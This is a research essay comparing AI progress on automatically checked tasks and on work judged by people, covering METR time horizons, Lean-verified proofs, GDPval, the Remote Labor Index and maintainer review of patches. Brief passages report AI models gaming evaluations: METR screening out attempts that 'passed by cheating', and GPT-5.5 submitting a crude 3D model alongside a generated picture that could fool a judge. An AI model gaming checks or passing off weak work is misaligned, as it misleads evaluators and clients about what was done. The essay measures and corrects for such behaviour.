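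Automatic scoring was evidently not enough to speed up progress on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such a restricted setting. If so, automatic scoring matters because it lets developers train on a task, and it helps mainly with the kinds of task they choose. This fits the first of the three claims set out at the start, that RLVR speeds up growth in the fields where developers use it, better than it fits a general law that growth is faster wherever answers are easy to check. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend.

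Progress on WeirdML has been fast even without acceleration. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, by the benchmark's creator, converts WeirdML scores into time horizons and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 5.8). The horizon grew from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

No human has been timed on these tasks, so the horizon lengths in hours should be treated with a lot of caution. Four language models estimated how long a typical AI researcher would take to reach each of five scores on 17 tasks, and their estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The creator estimated times for three tasks before looking at the models' estimates, and his were three to eight times shorter. Adjusting every task to match his estimates would shorten the horizons by a similar factor but lengthen the doubling time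 only to 5.7 months.

The individual results suggest that horizons jumped when reasoning models arrived but didn't grow faster afterwards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 1.9 hours in June 2024, and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, had one of 6.2 hours three months later. From o1-preview to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every six and a half months, compared with about every five months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Longer thinking would produce roughly this pattern in a setting that developers weren't training on. However, the interval for GPT-4's horizon runs from 4 to 51 minutes, so the earlier doubling time could have been anything from two and a half to ten months.

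Horizon lengths also differ within WeirdML. GPT-5 had a shorter horizon for high scores than for low ones, so at the same estimated human time it was more likely to fail when the target was 95% accuracy than when it was 50%. The benchmark's creator explains that a high score may need a clever idea and little code, while a moderate score on another task may need a lot of routine code, which AI writes easily. The estimated times may account for part of this gap, but the same program scores both kinds of result, so horizons can differ with the kind of difficulty even when the checking stays the same.

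Another test is whether expanding reinforcement learning sped up progress. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that greatly expanding it would bring very fast progress in 2025, especially on programming tasks that are easy to check, perhaps with a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. METR's horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. Progress was therefore faster, but it lacked the very large jumps one would expect from a simple account of reinforcement learning, even on the tasks that should have benefited most.

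The timing is consistent with RLVR having contributed to the acceleration, but it doesn't isolate RLVR's effect. Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that accelerated focus on programming and mathematics, so they can't be used to tell whether progress on hard-to-verify work sped up too.

### The trend in late 2026

By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for the leading model at the time of the forecast. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take more than a year.

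The interval was so wide because a horizon is easiest to measure when a model passes many tasks and fails many others of similar length. Once it passes nearly everything, the estimate depends on the few longest tasks, and the human times for those tend to be guesses rather than measurements. METR noted in March 2026 that results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

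METR responded with longer and more difficult tasks. In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the original trend's seven-month doubling time.

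The 27-hour figure from November isn't directly comparable with Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, because the two come from different tasks and the earlier figure was very uncertain. Treating them as one series would imply a doubling time of nearly eight months and suggest a sharp slowdown. Harder tasks can lower a model's horizon even if the model hasn't changed, so measuring a growth rate requires testing old and new models on the same tasks.

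Two problems with human time bear on whether the acceleration is real. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes would make growth look too fast while models passed through it. The best models passed through it between roughly 2023 and the end of 2024, so it can't explain the faster growth since then. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which the public data can't rule out. Those people would finish sooner than a typical professional, so long tasks would look shorter than they should, and recent models' true horizons would be longer and growing faster than measured.

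People still check automatically scored results. METR normally runs each model six times on every task, then uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find attempts that passed by cheating. Several people review the suspicious attempts and correct the scores. Without this review, models that became better at cheating would appear to have longer horizons. A full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

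The update also includes tasks that people have to judge, but there is no comparable doubling time for them yet. Matt Putz, a contributor to the update, expects such trends to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the field where checking has become easiest relative to the difficulty of the work. Most mathematics benchmarks only compare a final answer with a key, so a model can get full marks for a lucky guess or a faulty argument. Mathematicians want proofs, and refereeing a long proof can take experts weeks or months. A computer can do most of that checking if the proof is written in Lean, a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs.

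A Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even first uses the definition of "even" to write the numbers as 2a and 2b. It then uses an established rule of arithmetic to turn 2a + 2b into 2(a + b), which fits the definition. A small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms or something already proved. If a step doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof, however plausible it looks. A proof of a major theorem works the same way but has far more steps.

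Experts need to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. Lean can list the assumptions a proof uses. These checks take much less reading than the proof itself. For a correctly stated theorem, Lean comes close to the perfect verifier in the earlier calculations, because it almost never accepts a wrong proof.

Before AI, translating a proof into Lean was slow, skilled work, which limited how often proofs could be checked this way. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the proof was in Lean the next day. OpenAI published both versions on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also settles, in every dimension, two other central conjectures in analysis. One is the Kakeya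 conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, which human mathematicians had settled in three dimensions the year before.

In November, OpenAI released a second proof, which disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. This proof also passed verification in Lean. The conjecture held that a path along the edges of a polyhedron (a flat-sided shape like the cube, in any number of dimensions) can always connect two corners without becoming very long as the shape gains dimensions and faces. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), counts it as one of the two big open problems in her field.

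Checking at this level can help a model finish long work even without further training. Suppose a proof needs 500 smaller results, and a model proves each one correctly 99% of the time. It has less than a 1% chance of getting all 500 right on the first try. If Lean catches every error and the model can try again, it needs about 505 attempts to finish the proof. A business plan with 500 decisions has no equivalent check, so an early mistake may go unnoticed until the plan fails. Lean can't determine which 500 results the proof needs, though, so a model can still prove many true statements that don't help complete the proof.

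The two proofs show how far AI has advanced in a field with excellent checks, but we can't calculate a doubling time from them. Nobody knows how long a person would need to prove something that people had failed to prove since 1991. Measuring a horizon also requires data on failed attempts, which a list of solved problems leaves out. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so the number of steps in a proof is a poor guide to its length as a task.

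They are also weak evidence that Lean was the deciding factor. The formal version of the local smoothing proof came a day after the original, so Lean confirmed the result but probably didn't guide the search. Answer keys, a huge mathematical literature and longer thinking may all have contributed to the models' skill. A fairer test would compare areas of mathematics that Lean's library covers well with areas where it still lacks basic definitions. If automatic proof checking drives progress, AI should be advancing faster in the first group, after allowing for how much has been written about each.

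## Growth rates on work judged by people

Most work can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks a proof. Instead, a manager or client looks at the result and decides whether it is good enough. Three projects have had people judge AI work this way over several generations of models. They are the closest thing yet to a direct test of whether progress is slower on hard-to-verify work.

### Sixty thousand ratings by workers

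*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of the three studies. It drew its tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation, and kept the 62.6% on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least a tenth of a worker's time. GPT-5 then turned each task into scenarios of about 150 words that included all the necessary information. 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of up to 700 words.

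The raters were people in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each rater confirmed that a scenario was realistic, estimated how long the task would take a person, and scored five answers on a scale of 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 meant that the answer was "minimally sufficient" and a manager could use it without edits. An 8 meant that it matched the quality of an average worker's answer, and a 9 meant that it was better. By July 2026 the study had 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks, after the researchers threw out and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected.

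Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, and 27% scored 9. The success rate fell only from 60% to about 53% when tasks were ten times as long. With the slope of 0.86 used earlier for METR's software tasks, it would fall to 17%. Mertens and colleagues compare steep curves like METR's to a crashing wave, because tasks of a given length go from nearly impossible to nearly certain within a short time. They compare their own flat curve to a rising tide, because success improves on short and long tasks together.

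In the first version of the study, from April 2026, Mertens and colleagues estimated from more than 17,000 ratings that the time horizon doubled every 3.8 months between mid-2024 and late 2025. In the July version, the estimate fell to 2.7 months. METR's software horizon was doubling about every four months over much the same period. If horizons grew half as fast on work that only people can judge, the study should have found a doubling time of around eight months.

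Differences between occupations are also evidence against a large gap. The table shows eight of the 22 job families. The last column gives the change in the log-odds of success when a task is ten times as long.

| Job family | Answers scoring at least 7 | Average task length (hours) | Effect of tenfold length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 | −0.29 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 | −0.28 |
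| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 | −0.18 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 57.4% | 14.1 | −0.18 |
| Education and libraries | 61.0% | 7.5 | −0.15 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 | −0.06, not clearly different from zero |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 | +0.07, not clearly different from zero |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 | +0.06, not clearly different from zero |

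Models were no further ahead in computing than in management, and newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that training on code and mathematics mainly helps those fields. But the models only wrote short answers and could not run code, so the comparison leaves out much of what makes AI good at programming.

### How far to trust the 2.7 months

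The doubling time depends heavily on the flat slope. In the July fit to the best models of each period, doubling a task's length lowers the log odds by 0.093, while a year of progress raises them by 0.411. A year of progress therefore makes up for about 4.4 doublings of length, or one every 2.7 months. With METR's slope, each doubling of length would lower the log odds by 0.596, and the same yearly improvement would give a doubling time of about 17 months.

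For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which rose from about 60% to just over 70% on 90-minute tasks in 15 months. The odds of success on a given task grew about 1.5-fold each year, compared with about sixfold on METR's software tasks.

The horizons are also implausible. The July coefficients imply a 50% horizon of about 30 hours in spring 2024 and about 1,400 hours, or eight months of full-time work, in summer 2025. Ninety-nine percent of the tasks took less than about five days, so the second figure is far outside the range of the data. The April version put the spring 2024 horizon at three to four hours, so the extra ratings made the estimate for the same models roughly eight times as long.

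If raters accept some bad answers at random, the difference in measured success between short and long tasks shrinks by the same proportion as the difference between old and new models. The estimated doubling time then barely changes, but the odds of success appear to grow more slowly than they do, which may explain part of the contrast with software.

Errors in task length make the doubling time too short. Raters had to estimate the durations, nearly always after reading the AI answers, and random errors flatten the curve by mixing short tasks with long ones. Mertens and colleagues calculate that a typical error would have to be 5.5-fold to explain why their slope is so much flatter than METR's, which they consider implausible. But their simulation adds errors to the reported durations as though the reported durations were exact. If the reported durations already contain the errors, and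 their logarithms are roughly normally distributed, a typical error of about 2.4-fold would explain the difference. Correcting for a typical twofold error would lengthen the doubling time to nearly five months.

Raters may also miss more mistakes on longer tasks. Someone can read a two-page plan for a week-long project and find it sensible, but they would probably discover more of its problems by carrying it out. Missing those problems would flatten the curve too. If newer models also make more convincing mistakes, raters will overestimate their progress.

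The choice of tasks and the low pass mark make AI look better than it would in most jobs. GPT-4 had screened out work where language models seemed unlikely to help, and the scenarios leave out finding information, working with files and talking to colleagues. Fortune (2026) emphasised in its report on the study that AI still fell short of higher standards. Whether progress is faster or slower on high-quality work depends on the measure. The time horizon for answers scoring 9 doubled every 1.6 months, faster than for answers scoring at least 7. But the share of answers that fell short of a 9 took 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years for those that fell short of a 7.

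The study therefore makes it less likely that AI is barely improving at work judged by people, but it can't show that horizons grow as fast there as in software. Its newest models date from August 2025, so it doesn't cover later ones.

### GDPval: blind comparisons with experts

GDPval compares finished work by AIs, such as spreadsheets, slides and design files, with the work of professionals. *GDPVAL*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, describes how OpenAI collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts from the same occupation saw unlabelled work by an AI and a human and chose the better one. Each comparison took them over an hour.

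The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Claude often wrote in the first person. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The best of the original models, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

Patwardhan and colleagues found that the win rate of OpenAI's models rose roughly linearly, from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5 about 15 months later. This isn't necessarily slower than an exponential trend, because a steadily doubling horizon can produce a nearly straight line in the success rate. For example, if a model starts with a 20% success rate and its horizon doubles every four months with METR's slope, the success rate rises to 31%, 45%, 60% and 73% at four-month intervals.

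Scores then rose much faster than the earlier trend. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025 (reviewed in Arora, 2025), whereas extending the line from GPT-4o through GPT-5 would have given about 46%. In updated results, the best model won or tied roughly 74% of its comparisons.

Some later work replaces the experts with AI judges. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses a small Gemini model to choose the better piece of work, and finds that three such judges agree with each other 72–77% of the time. OpenAI's own automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time. Scores from AI judges can't simply be added to the series of scores from human experts, because a change of judge could look like a change in the AI models' ability.

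A win rate is also different from a time horizon. Two equally good experts would each beat the other half the time, whether the task took an hour or a month. An AI as good as the experts at every task length would therefore win 50% of the time at every length, so no single length would mark its 50% time horizon. In practice, AI won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks got longer, so someone could fit a curve to the results, but the estimated growth rate would depend on the slope they used. The rise in win rate from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would mean that the time horizon doubled every six months with METR's slope, or every four weeks with the slope from Mertens and colleagues' study.

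Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. When other experts re-examined tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, and in 23% of cases they preferred GPT-5's work. If those ratings are typical of all its losses, at most about 18% of GPT-5's work overall was unfit for use. The same work would therefore score 39% if it had to beat a professional's and more than 80% if it only had to be usable.

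GDPval still leaves out a difficult part of real jobs, because its task instructions are complete and nobody asks follow-up questions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse and had trouble working out the missing context.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) introduced an index of projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do, including architecture, animation, music, data analysis and web applications. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from the freelance platform Upwork, with a median of 11.5 hours of human work and a median price of $200. The index excludes physical work, direct contact with clients, and work whose results take a long time to judge.

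Three trained evaluators compare each AI's files with the freelancer's. The AI passes if a majority think that its work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds because nearly all the work fails. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

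At launch, the best agent passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later scores of 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the model's score as 41.3%, or 99 projects. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%, so more than half of the total increase since launch came with Fable 5.2.

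Part of the rise came from a better setup for the agents. The early agents had a budget of $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety later allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, with up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Rerunning the 2025 models with the later setup would show how much of the improvement came from the models.

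The success rate doubled about every three months over the whole period, but this is not the doubling time of a time horizon, and the rate can double only once more before it approaches 100%. The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons, but the method fitted poorly because success did not fall as projects got longer. An AI may be unable to transcribe music that a professional can transcribe quickly, yet finish in minutes coding or digital art that would take a professional hours.

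#### Which projects improved

In the first results, AI succeeded mostly at audio work such as separating vocals, at generating images for logos and advertisements, and at writing reports and retrieving data. The Center for AI Safety's examples from 2026 show progress in harder visual work, with smoother animations that match the sound better, more accurate floor plans and more detailed 3D models. But none of the three Fable 5 projects it shows would have passed as finished work. There are no published success rates by project type for Fable 5.2, so the jump to 41.3% can't be traced to particular kinds of project.

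Fixing faults that are easy to check could quickly improve AI's results on work that only people can judge. Scale Labs found incomplete work, such as shortened videos or missing files, in 35.7% of early failures, and corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files in 17.6%. A program could catch many of these faults. Similar problems appeared in GDPval, where Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five points with a prompt that told it to check its files carefully. If such fixes account for some of the progress on judged work, growth could slow once most of the remaining failures are due to poor quality, which already affected 45.6% of the early ones.

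The index also shows how unreliable an AI judge can be for measuring growth. The Center for AI Safety built one that could open files in the right applications, and adjusted its pass mark to match human judgements of older models. For two newer models, the AI judge's pass rates were 17.9% and 18.8%, while human raters' were 6.25% and 8.33%. It still ranked the models well, but it made progress look far too fast. One project required a 3D model and a realistic picture of a bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, so a human rater who looked only at the picture could miss it too.

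### Comparing the three

The odds of passing give a rough way to compare growth rates. Using them requires no assumption about how difficulty rises with task length, but judges' mistakes can distort them.

| | Mertens and colleagues | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Workers with at least six months' experience | Experts in the occupation | Three trained evaluators |
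| What passes | An answer a manager could use without edits | Work an expert thinks is as good as a professional's, or better | Work that matches the freelancer's and that a client would accept |
| Typical human time | 2.75 hours (median) | 7 hours (average) | 11.5 hours (median) |
| Period | Mid-2024 to August 2025 | May 2024 to December 2025 | October 2025 to November 2026 |
| Growth in the odds of passing | 1.5-fold a year | About 6-fold a year | About 27-fold in a year |
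| Doubling time of the horizon | 2.7 months, but very sensitive to the slope | Possible only with a fitted slope | None, because success does not fall with length |

The three growth rates show rapid improvement on work with no answer key, including tasks that require an agent to use many tools and deliver complete files. They don't show that progress is speeding up, because they cover different periods and kinds of work.

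They also agree that AI's level depends greatly on the standard it is held to. Epoch AI set an even stricter test by giving models its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 65% of the marks. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, even though two of them led its general index of AI ability.

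The strongest evidence against a large growth gap comes from the Remote Labor Index. If success fell with project length as steeply as it does on METR's tasks, and the horizon doubled every eight months, the pass rate would rise from 2.5% to about 6% in a year. If the horizon doubled every four months, the pass rate would reach about 13%. It actually reached 41.3%, though nobody has separated the effect of better models from that of larger budgets and better tools.

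## Same tasks, different checks: test suites against expert reviewers

Comparisons within one field can separate the effect of checking from many other differences between fields. Some researchers have looked for features that make one automatically scored programming task harder for AI than another of the same length. Others have asked experienced programmers whether they would accept code that had passed its tests.

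### Messy tasks

Real work often involves unclear goals, changing conditions and irreversible mistakes, which benchmark designers usually leave out. Kwa and colleagues tested whether such messiness affected their results. Two contractors and a researcher went through METR's longer software and research tasks and recorded which of 16 features each task had. A task's messiness score was the number of features it had.

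Four of the features concern checking. The task might need some manual scoring, hide some of the scoring rules, require sensible judgements about what the instructions leave out, or give the agent no ready way to check its answer as it works. The other features include a resource that the agent can use up, an opponent that exploits weak play, and an unusual constraint that rules out the routine solution.

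Models did worse on messier tasks than task length would predict. Each extra messiness feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, so success on a task at the model's 50% horizon would fall to about 42%. With the slope of 0.86 used earlier, one extra feature has the same effect as shortening the horizon by about a third, and two have the same effect as shortening it by more than half.

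This is a difference in how well models perform, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a difference in how fast they improve. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and cleaner halves. The messier half started lower, so its odds of success may have grown faster. For example, a rise from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds by nine, while one from 40% to 80% multiplies them by six.

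But even METR's messier tasks are quite tidy. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. They also chose the messiness features partly because they expected models to struggle with them, which probably exaggerates the link between messiness and failure. And since programs graded all the tasks, developers could have trained models on similar ones, including messy ones.

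Messiness can also affect people and AI in opposite ways. In one METR task, the agent must find a fact in a collection of local documents. The researchers made a messier version by giving the files and folders meaningless names and removing a hint about which document to look in. People took 53 minutes on the messier version instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The hint had mentioned "the AR report", but the document was called the ARA report. o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing, and guessed. Without the hint, it searched more widely.

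### Cheap checks within METR's tasks

In June 2026, an analyst with access to METR's task data looked more directly for the effect of easy checking. GPT-5.4 entered each task's working environment and rated the task on about 25 features, most of them with a yes or no. The features included whether an agent could check its exact score easily and without limit, whether it could check a reasonable substitute for the score, whether it could easily recover from mistakes, and whether familiar methods would be enough.

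The analyst then compared these ratings with how well four models had done, from Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.3-Codex. Longer tasks are harder anyway, so the analyst used residuals, which measure how far a model's success rate on a task differs from what the task's length predicts. Suppose a model has a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.86. Its success curve predicts success on 64% of attempts at a two-hour task and 36% at an eight-hour task. If it succeeds half the time on both, the two-hour task is 14 points harder than its length predicts and the eight-hour task is 14 points easier. If tasks that take little effort to check tend to be easier than their length predicts, the ease of checking may be helping.

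The analyst found no statistically significant effect in the expected direction for easy access to the exact score or for any other checking feature. The three features the analyst had named as most promising before running the full analysis all had small effects with wide confidence intervals, and one effect was in the opposite direction from the one expected. The only feature in the wider set to reach significance was whether the agent could solve the task by combining methods it already knew, and it did so barely and on only one of three measures.

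This is weak evidence against the theory that easy checking speeds up training. A program scores these tasks even when the agent can't see its score, so a developer could train on similar tasks either way. The tasks differed in whether the agent could check its work while doing them. Such checking can also help, as in the earlier example of a long proof in Lean, but that benefit is separate from faster training.

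The method could also have missed a real effect. GPT-5.4 had no reference solutions, so it may have misjudged how much original thinking a task needed, and the analyst checked only a limited number of its ratings. A yes-or-no rating also doesn't distinguish a slightly useful check from an excellent one. The analyst still believes AI is much stronger on some kinds of software task than others, and suspects the main reasons are how closely a task resembles training tasks and whether a solution can be improved in small steps.

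Kwa and colleagues had noticed such a pattern when they read models' attempts. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden mathematical function, and each test of a guess used up a limited resource. Models often couldn't tell whether their answer was right.

### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

A more direct approach is to grade the same work twice. On open-source software projects, a contributor submits a patch, which is a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. They consider whether the code works and whether other people will be able to understand, test and change it.

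METR first compared the two standards to explain why two findings seemed to conflict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, but METR had found in a randomised trial that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. Many of those tasks took about an hour, so a model that could finish half of them alone should have helped considerably.

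METR's *Research Update* (2025) took 18 tasks from that trial, which had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the human-written tests. Its code passed all the tests for a task 38% of the time (±19 points). METR staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none was fit to merge.

| Problem with the patch | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
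|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from core functionality, patches that passed had much the same problems as those that failed. One task was to write a function that shortens text without splitting emoji or accented characters. Claude's version passed 26 tests and worked the same way as the human version. But it reimplemented something the project already had, checked its inputs unnecessarily, and lacked proper tests or documentation.

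METR estimated that a person would need about 15 minutes to fix that patch, and an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four that passed. That average is about a third of the time the maintainers took to do such tasks from scratch. A patch that isn't fit to merge can therefore still save work, though somebody has to review it first.

Four passing patches are too few to estimate the acceptance rate reliably. Even if half of all passing patches were fit to merge, there would be a 6% chance of reviewers rejecting all four. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the code, and they weren't the projects' maintainers.

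METR (2026) avoided most of these problems in a larger comparison based on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's grader runs both the tests that failed because of the bug and tests that already passed and should still pass after the fix.

Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 bugs. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR counted 68% as a perfect score, so a model scored 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its patches.

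After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 points lower with maintainers than on the tests. METR's figures imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and about 23% were fit to merge, or 33% after the adjustment. The maintainers accepted about four in ten of the AI patches that passed, compared with nearly seven in ten human patches. They often rejected patches for poor style, but some patches broke other code or didn't fix the bug.

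The tests rarely rejected good patches. When maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests, they found good ones for only one of 27 bugs. METR made the review more lenient by asking maintainers to ignore whether a patch included its own tests. But the models had only one attempt, which made the review stricter than it is for human contributors, who usually get comments and try again. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the code quality problems.

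### How the horizon shrinks

METR also calculated a set of time horizons from each verdict. The last column gives the ratio between the two, based on the rounded figures.

| Model | Horizon if the patch must pass the tests | Horizon if it must be fit to merge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
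| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

A modest difference in acceptance can produce a ratio this large because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. With a slope of 0.86, a model with a 50-minute horizon passes the tests on about 83% of eight-minute tasks. If maintainers accept 60% of the passing patches, half of the model's patches for those tasks are fit to merge, so its horizon by that standard is eight minutes. With a slope of 2, the same acceptance rate would cut the horizon only to about 22 minutes. If maintainers accepted fewer than half of the passing patches at every length, the model would have no 50% horizon, even if it passed every test.

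The human times probably exaggerate the ratio. SWE-bench sorts tasks into broad ranges of estimated time, and the calculation treats every task of under 15 minutes as taking about four minutes. Some of the horizons in the table are even shorter, so they fall outside the range of the data. Kwa and colleagues timed people on four of the under-15-minute tasks, and the average was 33 minutes. Their two timings for tasks in the one-to-four-hour range averaged 132 minutes, close to the 120 minutes assumed. Adjusting the scale to match these timings would change Sonnet 4.5's horizons from 50 and eight minutes to roughly 92 and 44 minutes, and the ratio would fall from about six to about two. Six timings are too few to determine the size of the correction, but they make it fairly clear that the ratio should be smaller.

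The choice of whom to time matters just as much on METR's own code. Kwa and colleagues had models and outside contractors work on issues from an internal project, which were not selected for being checkable by a program. Maintainers graded the patches as they would grade a colleague's. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The models did much worse than their horizons predicted when task length was based on the maintainers' times, but about as well as predicted when it was based on the contractors' times. That suggests that the effect of being unfamiliar with a project can be mistaken for an effect of human grading. The experiment covered only a handful of issues and three models from 2024.

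### Is the gap closing?

In the about 15 months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5, the horizon doubled roughly every four months for passing tests and roughly every seven and a half months for merging. The order reverses if the comparison starts with Opus 4, four months before Sonnet 4.5. In those four months, the horizon for merging doubled, while the horizon for passing tests grew by less than half. METR estimates that the doubling time was 9.8 months longer under the maintainers' standard, with a confidence interval from two months shorter to 158 months longer. METR calls the evidence on growth too noisy for a confident conclusion.

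The scores themselves give a slightly clearer picture. The next table compares how fast the two scores rose, in percentage points a year.

| Comparison | How much more slowly the maintainers' score rose | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted for human patches | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five models, unadjusted | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Only models that led the field at release | 4.1 | 12.1 |
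| Sphinx project only | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest project only | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| scikit-learn project only | −12.1 (it rose faster) | 10.0 |

METR calls this weak evidence that progress is slower under maintainer review. It is even weaker evidence of a growth gap, because the maintainers' score would rise more slowly than the test score even if they always accepted the same share of passing patches. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's patches passed the tests for 30 of the 95 bugs, and Sonnet 4.5's passed for 63. Across all five models, the test score rose by about 28 points a year. The adjusted figures imply that maintainers accepted about 58% of passing patches. If that share never changed, their score would rise by about 16 points a year. That is 12 points a year slower than the test score, close to the 9.6-point gap METR measured.

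If reviewers accepted a constant share of the solutions that pass the tests, and that share were above one half, every horizon would shorten by about the same factor. The main result is therefore what one would expect if horizons were shorter under expert review but grew at the same rate. It doesn't rule out a difference in growth rates, because the two projects with the largest differences may be more typical than scikit-learn, and the newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

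The kinds of failure also changed as models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, the share of mergeable patches hardly rose, but many failures shifted from failed tests to code quality alone. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as Anthropic's models, but its code quality was much worse. Two models with similar test results can therefore differ a lot in how much of their work a maintainer would accept, so a trend based on five models is very sensitive to which models are included.

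The gap between test results and reviewers' judgments may be wider for larger patches. The human patches in the SWE-bench study changed about 17 lines of code on average, while those in the earlier study changed more than 500. In that earlier study, METR found none of the AI patches fit to merge. If tests miss more of the problems reviewers find as patches get longer, then as models take on longer tasks, their horizons would grow faster when measured by tests than by reviewers. But the two studies used different reviewers, and the earlier one counted missing tests as a fault, so the comparison is only suggestive. A better test would be to have the same maintainers review short and long patches from the same model.

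### Cheating on the check

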